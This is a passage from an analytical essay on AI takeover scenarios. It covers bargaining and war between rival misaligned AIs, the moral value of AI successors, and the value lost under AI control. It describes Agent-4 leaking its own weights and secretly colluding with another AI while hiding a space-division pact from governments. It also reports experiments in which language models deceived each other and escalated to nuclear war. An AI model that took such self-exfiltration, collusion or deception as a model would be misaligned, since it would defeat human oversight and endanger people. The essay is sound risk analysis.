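times as capable as its rival. A one-month lead makes it 1.06 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, twice as capable if it doubles every month, and about 20 times as capable if it doubles every week. Soares expects one AI to gain so decisive an advantage that any fight over resources would be short. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that sudden jumps in capability would seem to favour a single winner, but leaves open whether to expect them.

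A lead is worth less if rivals can copy the leading AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* in which the leading American company has two rivals only a month behind it and a Chinese company trails by more than six months. To gain computers and an ally, the leading company's misaligned AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal it, and the Chinese company catches up within weeks. Agent-4 later leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it.

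Whether copies of an AI become rivals depends on their goals. A million copies of a squiggle maximiser share the goal of filling the universe with squiggles, so they can act together. But if each copy of a reward-seeking system aims to keep its own reward counter high, the copies have different goals, and even one company's AI could split into factions.

In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, discussed a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything. This is plausible because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026, but by the time of a takeover, a few weeks might be enough for one AI to leave the others behind. A reasonable guess is that in about two out of five takeovers, at least two AIs with different goals would hold real power when humans lost it.

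### Why a deal should beat a war

War wastes resources, so two rival AIs have a reason to settle, just as people and an AI would before a takeover. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers a model of why rational states sometimes fight anyway, and the same model works for AIs.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and A would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth

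0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

to A, and

0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

to B. A should accept anything above 50. B should accept anything above 30, which means letting A have up to 70. So any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. If the whole prize counts as 1, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and the two c's are the costs of war. The more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

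The model assumes that neither side likes to gamble. An AI with a linear goal is indifferent between 60 for certain and a 60% chance of 100, but one with diminishing returns prefers the certain 60, which widens the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If both valued a share by its square root, even a war that destroyed nothing would be worth the same as a certain 36 to A and a certain 16 to B, so any split that gave A between 36 and 84 would be better for both. An AI whose single project needed 90% of the prize might prefer to gamble.

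### Secrets and overconfidence

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 80%, and B puts its own at 60%. At least one of them is wrong, but neither knows which, so A demands at least 70, B concedes at most 50, and they fight.

In general, the two sides can make a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 100% plus the share of the prize they would together lose by fighting. In the example, the estimates add up to 140%, but the losses are only 20% of the prize. Cosmic stakes could make this condition very hard to meet. If a war on Earth only delayed both AIs by a year, each would lose about one in five billion of the galaxies, by Ord's figure. Two AIs with linear goals would then fight if their estimates added up to even a millionth of a percentage point more than 100%. A deal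 would be possible despite larger errors in their estimates if the war might destroy both AIs or would waste whole galaxies.

Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they could avoid this kind of war by sharing what they know. But each gains by bluffing. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without ruining it.

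AIs may have a way round this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could make copies of itself and let its rival inspect them until the rival was satisfied. To protect its war plans, the AI might allow the inspection only inside a sealed computer that reported nothing but the odds of victory.

However, the rival would have to know that the copy was genuine. An AI could erase its memory of a hidden weapons factory before copying itself, and no inspection of the copy would find the factory. Clifton describes a related problem with two robots that play a game by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but reading it proves little unless something guarantees that it controls the robot's finger. Inspection would probably work much better between AIs that had already opened their factories and computers to each other, but they would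 be reluctant to do this while they still feared an attack.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two AIs could agree on the odds of winning a fight and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to leave each other alone.

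Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it struck first, but only 45% of the time if B did. With the same costs as before, a surprise attack is worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can give both as much as striking first would. Cyberattacks could create such an advantage, because an AI that disabled its rival's computers in the first second might never face retaliation.

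A rapid shift in power causes a similar problem. Suppose A would win a war 60% of the time today but only 10% next month, because B is improving faster. War today is worth 50 to A. B could promise A 55 permanently, but by next month A's threat to fight would be worth nothing, and B could take back almost everything. If A foresees this, it attacks today. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* argues that commitment problems already create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states in the approach to advanced AI. These problems would be more extreme between two AIs that redesigned themselves every week.

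Software can make some commitments that people can't. Clifton describes a construction by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in which two programs read each other's code and then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Neither side can gain by switching to a different program, because the other side's program would then defect. Rival AIs could also build a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty, then hand power to it.

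Both remedies take time to set up. Center on Long-Term Risk lists strategic pressures early in AI development among the reasons AIs might still fight despite being able to inspect and bind themselves. That seems right. Two mature superintelligences would probably avoid most wars, but they might not both reach maturity if one had good reason to attack in the first month.

### Prizes that cannot be split

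If two AIs wanted something that only one of them could have, there might be no way to split it that both preferred to fighting. Fearon considers this the least convincing explanation for war, since people can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts.

Clifton describes a version for countries that trust the same war simulator. They simulate the war and give the territory to whichever side wins. With the earlier numbers, A would get an average of 60 and B an average of 40, instead of 50 and 30 from a real war. But the loser can reject the result. If B lost the simulation, it would have nothing, and a real war would still be worth 30 to it. This is why Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is one of commitment.

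Rivals may go to war over something they cannot divide. This cause of war hardly matters for AIs that want more of something, because galaxies are easy to divide. It matters more for some distorted human goals. An AI that wanted to rule every mind in existence could not share that rule with a rival that wanted the same.

### Divided universes and merged goals

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two rival AIs join forces and then divide space with a third. Agent-4 and the Chinese system, which becomes Deep-2, combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into a joint organisation, so that neither can seize power without the other. By late November 2027 they have influence over several armies but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They then approach Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its makers, and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of everything else.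 Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies the last quarter.

To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a new one called Consensus-1. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the cables between many of the remaining chips. Even at the end, the AIs are not entirely sure that they have built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals, which is the same alignment problem their makers face.

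The terms look generous to the misaligned pair. If they had a 10% chance of winning, a war would be worth 90 to Elara-3 before subtracting the harm it would do, so Elara-3 should settle for 25 only if it put that harm at 65 or more. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts the deal because it hates the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain share to risking everything. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic. The scenario's main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful version partly because it was easier to model.

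Humans keep a quarter of space in this story, so it is not a full takeover. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, nobody in the negotiations would have asked for Earth on humanity's behalf. A division among squiggle maximisers would produce several kinds of worthless tiling. The outcome would be much better if one of the AIs pursued something of value, since even a tenth of the galaxies would be worth a great deal.

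Two AIs could both get more by merging than by dividing the universe if one object can satisfy both goals. Suppose A wants squiggles, B wants spirals, and a hybrid shape counts as 80% of each. An even division gives each AI 50% of what it could have achieved alone, while filling the universe with hybrids gives each 80%. If no hybrid existed, a merged system that maximized a weighted sum of the two goals, with 0.6 on squiggles and 0.4 on spirals, would make only squiggles whenever the two shapes took the same resources. B would never agree to that, so the merged goal would have to guarantee B a share. Merging therefore still ends in tiling, with either one compromise shape or two separate shapes.

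Bargaining could also change what an AI wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might rewrite its own goal to become better at cooperating, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This works only if others can see at least part of the goal. An AI that came to value keeping its word for its own sake might honour promises it had made to people, though it could just as easily limit the change to promises made to other AIs.

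### Threats

An AI that could not beat its rival might still extort something from it. In an example from Clifton, a threatener demands resources and a target decides whether to hand them over.

| | The threatener makes the threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | Target −5, threatener +5 | Both 0 |
| The target refuses | Target −10, threatener −2 | Both 0 |

The threatener loses 2 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so a rational target might assume it is bluffing. The threat becomes credible if the threatener has visibly removed its option to back down, which may be easier for software than for people. Making the threat then benefits the threatener, on average, if the target gives in more than two times in seven. A target that has visibly committed itself never to give in should receive no threats.

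Rival AI systems may race to be the first to commit to not backing down. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. When the drivers can't coordinate and each chooses at random, in equilibrium each refuses to swerve 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. Over a hundred separate disputes, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%.

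Rivals could make more careful commitments, such as a promise to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a fair split. This fails if they disagree about what is fair. Another proposal in the research agenda is a surrogate goal. The target adopts a new aversion to something harmless, such as the existence of green cubes, and makes it slightly easier to threaten than anything the target already cares about. A rational threatener then threatens to make green cubes. If it carries out the threat, the result is some green cubes instead of something much worse.

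People could be hostages in such disputes. If an AI even slightly prefers to keep humans alive, its rivals have a reason to threaten them, which they would lack if no AI cared about humans. Threats that are carried out are also the main way rivalry could lead to futures worse than an empty universe.

### How language models behave in a crisis

The experimental evidence on conflict between AIs comes from language models playing games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced what they would do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one,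 and only that model was told.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing an action only slightly less extreme.

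The models also misled one another. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in more serious confrontations it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six out of eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on an opponent that had come to expect restraint. As in Fearon's model, the players had private intentions and good reasons to hide them, which led to conflict.

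Earlier experiments summarised by Payne had mixed results. In nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

These results are very weak evidence of how superintelligences would behave. Each pair of different models played only six games. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the effect of its scenario. More importantly, the models could not inspect each other's code, build a referee or merge, all of which might allow superintelligences to avoid a war. The games do provide some evidence that systems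 trained on human writing can pick up the human habit of treating any concession as weakness. That would matter if the AIs that took over had goals that were distorted versions of human ones.

### Competition without end

If rivals neither merged nor made a lasting peace, competition might determine what the universe contained. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls this result an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or become farmers.

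The economist Robin Hanson has described a version in space, in which colonists that use resources for anything except spreading gradually lose out to those that only spread. Bostrom has suggested an even bleaker case, in which digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. People sometimes call this loss of everything that doesn't aid growth "value erosion". It would also affect a squiggle maximiser, because making squiggles would not help it defeat its rivals.

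The strength of the pressure would depend on how long it lasted. An AI that starts with one star can double its territory only about 71 times before it runs out of reachable stars. Suppose one AI doubles its territory each round, while another uses a little of its resources to make squiggles and grows by a factor of 1.98. After 71 rounds, the second still has about half as much territory as the first. If it made so many squiggles that it grew by a factor of only 1.5, it would have about a billionth as much. A race for empty space would therefore leave an AI far behind if it diverted a large share of its resources, but would hardly affect one that diverted a small share.

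The pressure would continue after all the stars were claimed only if AIs could take territory from one another. Assadi lists three things that could stop it: a world government, strong coordination between the competitors, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition would certainly win when all three were missing, its probability can be found by multiplying the chances that each is missing. If the rivals have no common ruler, for example, a 50% chance that coordination fails and a 40% chance that defence is weak would give a 20% chance of an evolutionary future.

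AIs can also protect their goals in ways hunter-gatherers couldn't, by storing them exactly, checking for errors and reversing any drift. A patient squiggle maximiser could behave like a pure coloniser for a billion years without losing its goal of making squiggles. Competition would then only delay the tiling. But if the threat from rivals never ended, the AI could never spare the resources for squiggles, and the universe would stay full of whatever was best at holding territory.

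### What rivalry would mean for people

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A month's delay to keep Earth habitable would barely affect an AI with no rivals, but it could put an AI in a race far behind. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month, its share falls from a half to a third. A slight preference for keeping people alive would not be nearly enough to justify that loss.

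If Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage, there would be no long race, and people would soon be at the mercy of a single system. Two AIs could also agree to pause together, which would leave their shares unchanged, or the one that cared about people could offer the other something small in return for leaving Earth alone. So rivalry is deadly mainly when the AIs cannot trust each other, and it may even help people when they can. If each AI independently has a 50% chance of having some motive to spare people, the chance that at least one does is 75% with two AIs and 87.5% with three. AIs trained on similar text would probably resemble each other, which makes the real benefit smaller.

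*The Polarity Problem* suggests that people could keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do, but warns that they could also become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs. People would have little to offer a coalition once AIs no longer depended on human workers and armies.

Peace among AIs would not always be good for people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, along with conflict and miscoordination, as one of the main ways that systems of several AIs can fail. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries about an arms control treaty but not about their agreement to divide space.

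### How much rivalry changes the estimate

The table gives rough chances for takeovers in which at least two AIs with different goals hold power at first. Threats don't have a row because they could occur in any of these cases.

| What the rivals do | Chance | What fills the universe | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide it | 35% | A different use in each territory | 30% |
| Merge their goals | 25% | One compromise, or fixed shares | 35% |
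| Fight until one wins | 25% | The winner's choice, minus what the war destroyed | 60% |
| Compete without end | 15% | Whatever holds territory best | 70% |

Peaceful outcomes get more than half of the probability because AIs would gain from avoiding war and would have better ways to secure those gains than states do. War still gets a quarter because the most dangerous period comes early, before those methods are ready. Human extinction is least likely where the AIs can make deals, since one of them might bargain for people, and most likely where any AI that stopped to protect people would fall behind its rivals.

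Weighting the last column by the chances gives about a 45% chance of extinction, compared with about 40% for a single AI. If several AIs hold power in two takeovers out of five, the overall chance of extinction rises only to about 42%. Part of that increase may be double-counted, because the 40% already partly allows for races. Rivalry has a larger effect on what fills the universe. In about 14% of all takeovers, rival AIs would divide the galaxies between different goals, which makes it more likely that at least one territory contains something of value.

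## Judging whether what the AI builds would have moral value

The value of what an AI builds depends on whether the AI or anything it creates would be conscious, meaning that it would have subjective experiences. It also depends on whether the lives of these conscious beings would go well, and on whether a good future needs more than happy minds.

### Whether efficient thinking needs experience

In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably feel nothing. Deep Blue beat the best human chess player without any experience of chess, and stock markets predict how companies will do without being aware of anything. A sneeze involves a convulsion and a separate sensation, and in principle someone could wire up a body with no brain to sneeze without feeling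 it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect thinking to be similar, with one set of machinery that solves a problem and another that produces the feeling of solving it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that feelings serve some function in people, perhaps by helping us reflect on our own thoughts. But different mechanisms can often serve the same function. Fireflies make light with their own enzymes, while deep-sea anglerfish keep glowing bacteria. An AI that started with something like feelings could find a more efficient mechanism for the same function and then discard the feelings. In *Losing the Future*, from the same supplement, they add that the most efficient decision-maker would not run on pleasure and pain. Deep Blue would not have played better if it had sought pleasure instead of a higher chance of winning.

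Their most formal example is AIXI, an equation for an ideal reasoner that considers every program that could be producing its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nothing in the equation looks like self-awareness, which is good evidence that steering the world does not logically require experience. But AIXI needs infinite computing power, so it is poor evidence about whether a mind can work efficiently without experience. A real machine, unlike AIXI, has to choose what to pay attention to, and consciousness may have something to do with how a limited mind makes that choice.

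Soares gave a figure in 2022. If people produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, he was about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He does not mean that a few in every thousand would turn out to have feelings. He means that almost none would if his theory of consciousness is right, and that the theory could be wrong. Suppose half of them would be conscious if it is wrong. The chance that any particular one is conscious is then about

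0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5%, nearly all of which comes from doubt about the theory. Someone who gave the theory even odds would get 25%. Soares thinks human consciousness depends on accidents of our evolution, but he did not set out the theory in full, so even odds seem more reasonable than 90%.

### The case that experience is common

Barnett argued in 2024 that there is no clear reason to expect misaligned AIs to be less conscious than aligned ones. Many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Many theories of consciousness also set conditions that a machine could meet. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information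 available to many specialised processes at once. An AI that had to act in a complicated world with limited computing power might need to share information in this way.

The evidence that octopuses are conscious comes largely from their behaviour, which can mislead. Soares also uses sneezing to make this point. If what mattered morally were silently telling oneself "I sneezed", the fact that dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as people wouldn't show that dogs tell themselves this too. One of Barnett's commenters gives another reason people resist the argument. Those who see intelligence as a process of optimisation tend to regard joy, curiosity and consciousness as things humans value, not as what makes humans effective. For them, octopuses are at most evidence that evolution tends to produce conscious animals, which is little help in working out what a planner needs.

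Barnett's argument is more convincing for the first misaligned AIs than for their distant successors. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that a model trained to predict people might copy some of the mechanisms behind human feelings. Repeated redesign would give an AI many opportunities to remove those mechanisms. Barnett also seems right that alignment does not by itself make a system conscious, since aligned and misaligned AIs would probably have similar designs and training, and they would differ more in what they chose to create.

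### Whether anyone would want conscious minds to exist

A conscious AI need not value consciousness. A squiggle maximiser might enjoy its work enormously, but it would still turn almost everything into squiggles, so its own enjoyment would be a tiny part of the universe. Consciousness, like other things people value, would probably be widespread only if something powerful wanted it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness is significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences is lower still. They would not be shocked if it did, because pleasure and consciousness are less peculiar things to value than humour, so training could plausibly produce a preference for them.

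Barnett replies that humans don't especially want to fill the universe with happy beings either. People usually create conscious animals to eat them, and many would prefer a wilderness to a data centre full of contented minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether their AI workers were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious workers were more efficient, and the answer would be much the same if AIs were in charge. AIs trained on human text might even care more about total wellbeing than people do. Barnett concludes that aligning AI could plausibly be neutral for a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing regardless of who has it, but thinks it is clearly valuable for anyone who cares specifically about people alive today.

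Greenblatt, who expects production to use very little computing power, objects that most of the value in either future would come from elsewhere. Minds designed to have good lives could contain far more value per computer than minds designed for a job, so the value of a future depends on how many resources go to someone trying to create good lives. Suppose people trying to do that own 10% of all wealth, and people who compete for status own the other 90%. The status seekers might spend most of their money on land on Earth and the most attractive stars, which would let the first group buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. A human society could therefore do a great deal of good even if only a small minority were altruistic. In an AI with several goals, the spare galaxies could likewise go to a minor goal, but that goal might be making squiggles.

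Another commenter answered Barnett with a toy model in which a million possible sets of values use human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. Your values get a thousandth of the weight if humanity weighs its thousand sets equally, but a millionth on average if an AI's values are drawn at random from the million. Human control is therefore a thousand times better by your standards. Barnett asked whether the same reasoning would also count against future generations, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The commenter replied that future humans would still share much more background with people today than an AI would.

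The thousandfold gap is too large, because the model treats any two different sets of values as having nothing in common. Two people who disagree about the best future can each think the other's is quite good. But the model does show why people shouldn't be indifferent just because they don't know an AI's values, since someone whose values already have some influence has a lot to lose from a new draw of values.

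### Which AIs would be good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

so a good successor has to produce a future at least 90% as valuable as the aligned one. This is a demanding standard. A machine civilisation half as good as the best that humans could achieve would fail it, though it would be immensely better than squiggles.

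Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to companies as to our children. Many people feel that AIs will be something like our children and that we should be happy for them whatever they do, but an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something only distantly related to profit. He also worries that developers will make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy. Whether an AI deserves kind treatment is a different question from whether it should decide the future, and someone who confuses the two could give control of the universe to a likeable AI whose goals have no value.

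However, he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. If aligning AI is very difficult, humanity is a little like a species that arrived first and must decide whether to make way for aliens. If the roles were reversed, we would want the aliens to consider making way for us, so by the golden rule we should sometimes make way for them.

Christiano supports this with an argument from decision theory that uses a deliberately implausible plan. A civilisation simulates a planet and lets evolution run until it produces intelligent beings. Shortly before the beings reach their makers' level of technology, the makers show them the real world and give them control of it. Because the beings run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than their makers and be harder to wipe out. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, receive one somewhere else, and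 avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

A selfish civilisation could ruin the arrangement by accepting a new world while keeping its old one. So the makers first test whether each simulated civilisation would hand over control, and release only those that would. If one civilisation in ten passes, the makers need ten attempts on average to find one.

Even a selfish civilisation might have a reason to take part, because it could not be sure whether it was running the test or taking it. Let q be the chance that it is taking the test. If it agrees to hand over control, it gains a world worth 1 when it is simulated and loses everything when it is real. If it refuses, it keeps a 90% chance of a good future when it is real and gets nothing when it is simulated. Agreeing is better when

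q × 1 > (1 − q) × 0.9

which means q above about 47%. If each real civilisation ran ten simulations, ten in eleven of the civilisations facing this choice would be simulated, so q would be about 91%.

Christiano himself calls the idea insane and hopelessly hard to carry out. A commenter doubts that the makers could predict what an alien society would do, particularly once it was running large simulations of its own. A civilisation might also learn to look generous without being generous, which would defeat the test.

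Even if the argument works, it gives little comfort about a takeover. It favours successors that would give up control to spare others a risk of extinction, and an AI that has seized the world by force has done nearly the opposite. The argument is also easier to apply to evolved beings, whose history resembles ours, than to a system trained by gradient descent. Christiano guessed that the value of unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might make up for 25% of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI, but said that further thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. He still strongly prefers aligned AI, since people who keep control can create other kinds of mind later.

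Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends a more cautious handover. People would choose AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them, and would let those AIs make most high-stakes decisions only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. In a takeover, people don't get to choose the AI or decide when it has passed enough tests.

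### How the verdict depends on ethics

An AI could fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much pleasure as it can, forever. According to hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, this would be close to the best possible universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably be a tragedy compared with what could have existed, because nobody in it would care about anyone else, do anything new or live a full life. Learning more about the brains would not resolve this disagreement.

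On a preference view, a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want. If the tiny brains want their pleasure to continue, they have everything they want, but if they are too simple to want anything, they may not count at all.

Preference views also raise the possibility that an AI could matter morally without being conscious, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses in an interview recorded in December 2025 and presented by Qureshi and Wiblin. One possible obstacle is that a rational agent may need conscious experience to justify its beliefs, though Mogensen is not sure that this is right either. If desires count morally even when nobody feels them, a squiggle maximiser would be getting what it wants on a cosmic scale.

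How much value a squiggle universe has depends on how preferences add up. If each mind counts once, and the AI uses only a billionth of its matter for minds, the squiggle universe has about a billionth of the value of one filled with equally satisfied minds. The two would be comparable in value only if the strength of a single desire could count without limit.

People who value variety and relationships would hope for something like a civilisation of machines with friendships, projects and art. Soares suspects that such a civilisation might have some value even without consciousness. He imagines crystalline aliens who have no feelings but do have a fascinating history and are good to talk to. He thinks humanity might, on reflection, prefer a universe with them to one where people never meet any aliens. Many philosophers would say that he is valuing the aliens for what they would do for us.

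| What the AI builds | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Variety and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles, with no consciousness | Worthless | Worthless, unless unfelt desires count | Worthless |
| Squiggles, by an AI that enjoys its work | Slightly good | Slightly good | Nearly worthless |
| Tiny minds in constant pleasure | Close to the best possible | Excellent if they want what they have | Far from the best, perhaps worthless |
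| Conscious machines with friends, projects and art | Good, but with less pleasure per kilogram | Good | Possibly close to the best |
| The same civilisation without consciousness | Worthless | Depends on whether unfelt desires count | Disputed |

All three views judge a future by what it contains. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* focuses instead on niceness. Carlsmith thinks a key part of niceness is responding directly to the preferences of the beings one meets. For example, a nice person who woke up in an alien civilisation would not kill everyone, even if they could get away with it and the aliens had quite different values. Someone who cares about this has a reason to respect the wishes of AIs with strange goals, but also a reason to condemn a takeover that killed billions of people against their will, even if a splendid machine civilisation followed.

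### How much of the value AI control would keep

Greenblatt roughly estimates that, compared with a future under Greenblatt's own control, human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value", while AI control is "more like 1/9 of the value". This seems to mean that human control keeps two thirds of the value and AI control keeps one ninth, which would make human control six times as valuable as AI control. Greenblatt is very unsure of these numbers.

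The estimate for humans is based on expecting more than half of the universe's computing power to go to whatever people chose after careful and partly altruistic reflection. Greenblatt thinks thoughtful people would reach similar conclusions, whereas training could leave AIs with specific and rather messy values. Even if two agents both wanted to create good experiences, they might disagree about which were best, and one might value the other's favourite at only a hundredth of its own. If gaps that large are common, a ninth is too high, unless a fair number of AIs would come much closer to human values.

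The fractions exclude acausal trade with distant civilisations, which Greenblatt thinks might provide half the value of misaligned AI control. Including it would roughly double the one-ninth figure, but humans could make such trades too.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) gives reasons to expect a better result. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely. A takeover shows that developers failed to make the AI accept limits on its power, but Davidson argues that it is weaker evidence about the AI's other values, because an AI with good aims might also seize power to achieve them.

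But a growing share of training takes place in automated environments, which reward a system for finishing tasks. A system trained this way could come to value steady progress, well-organised code and avoiding anything unnecessary. A universe devoted to those values might contain almost nothing that people care about. Davidson expects AIs with some training in kindness would waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value.

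Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because a human who seized the world might be vengeful or sadistic. This is compatible with Greenblatt's view, because Greenblatt compares AI control with control by humanity in general, which is much less likely than a would-be dictator to have those traits.

A commenter on Greenblatt's figures thinks the expected value of AI control is negative, partly because they give extra weight to suffering. They also worry that a misaligned AI would have a bad influence on civilisations elsewhere through acausal trade and threats. Greenblatt sees no strong reason to expect extremely bad outcomes, and thinks civilisations could mostly avoid carrying out threats because doing so wastes resources.

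The disagreement depends on quite small probabilities. Greenblatt guesses that the worst use of a computer might be five times as bad as the best use is good. A chance p of a universe devoted to the worst use would then cancel out a ninth of the best possible value if

5p = 1/9

which makes p about 2.2%. The estimate of 0.05% for the worst possible future would remove only a quarter of a percentage point from Greenblatt's 11%. So the commenter's conclusion requires a much higher chance of extreme suffering, a much greater weight on suffering, or a harmful influence on other civilisations that outweighs what happens here.

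### If aliens would otherwise use the galaxies

An empty universe is a convenient zero point, but if nobody from Earth ever went into space, aliens might eventually settle the galaxies we could have reached. An AI that got there first would deprive them of those galaxies, so its squiggles could be worse than human extinction without an AI. Greenblatt thinks misaligned AI control is probably somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth spreading through space, because aliens might use the resources instead, but considerably better than nobody ever using them.

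In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché separates two hypotheses. One is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The other is that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as theirs. If both are true, human extinction would lose little value in the long run. But a misaligned AI that spread from Earth would still cause a serious loss, since it would take galaxies that aliens might have used well.

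Riché estimates that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources that humanity left unclaimed. The figure assumes evidential decision theory, on which people should consider what their choices indicate about similar civilisations elsewhere as well as what those choices cause. With Greenblatt's ninth for the AI and a value of a for alien control, on the same scale, the AI is worse than leaving the galaxies to aliens when

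0.84 × a > 1/9

or when alien control is worth more than about 13% of the best future. That is a low bar if aliens resemble humans in what they value, and a high one if they don't.

Soares expects an average alien species to use the universe better than a misaligned AI but much worse than humans. He gives odds of two or three to one against many advanced alien species being conscious, but he is far less hopeful about AIs. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so some of humanity's neighbours might be squiggle maximisers.

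The nearest aliens could be close enough to claim most of what Earth could otherwise reach. Soares argues that intelligent life appeared fairly early in the universe's history, as we would expect if aliens are common and quickly fill the available space. He suggests that humanity might have first claim to a sphere of stars about 250 million light years in radius. A civilisation from Earth could travel at most about 16 billion light years, so this sphere would be about four millionths of the volume within reach. A takeover would then affect far fewer than 20 billion galaxies, but the comparison between human and AI control of that smaller region would not change.

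A commenter on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* points out that much of the expected value of the future may come from cases in which humanity and aliens hardly overlap, because there is more to gain or lose when no aliens will arrive. If there is a 90% chance that aliens would recover everything and a 10% chance that they don't exist, the long-run loss from extinction is still a tenth of what it would be in a universe known to be empty.

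### A rough estimate

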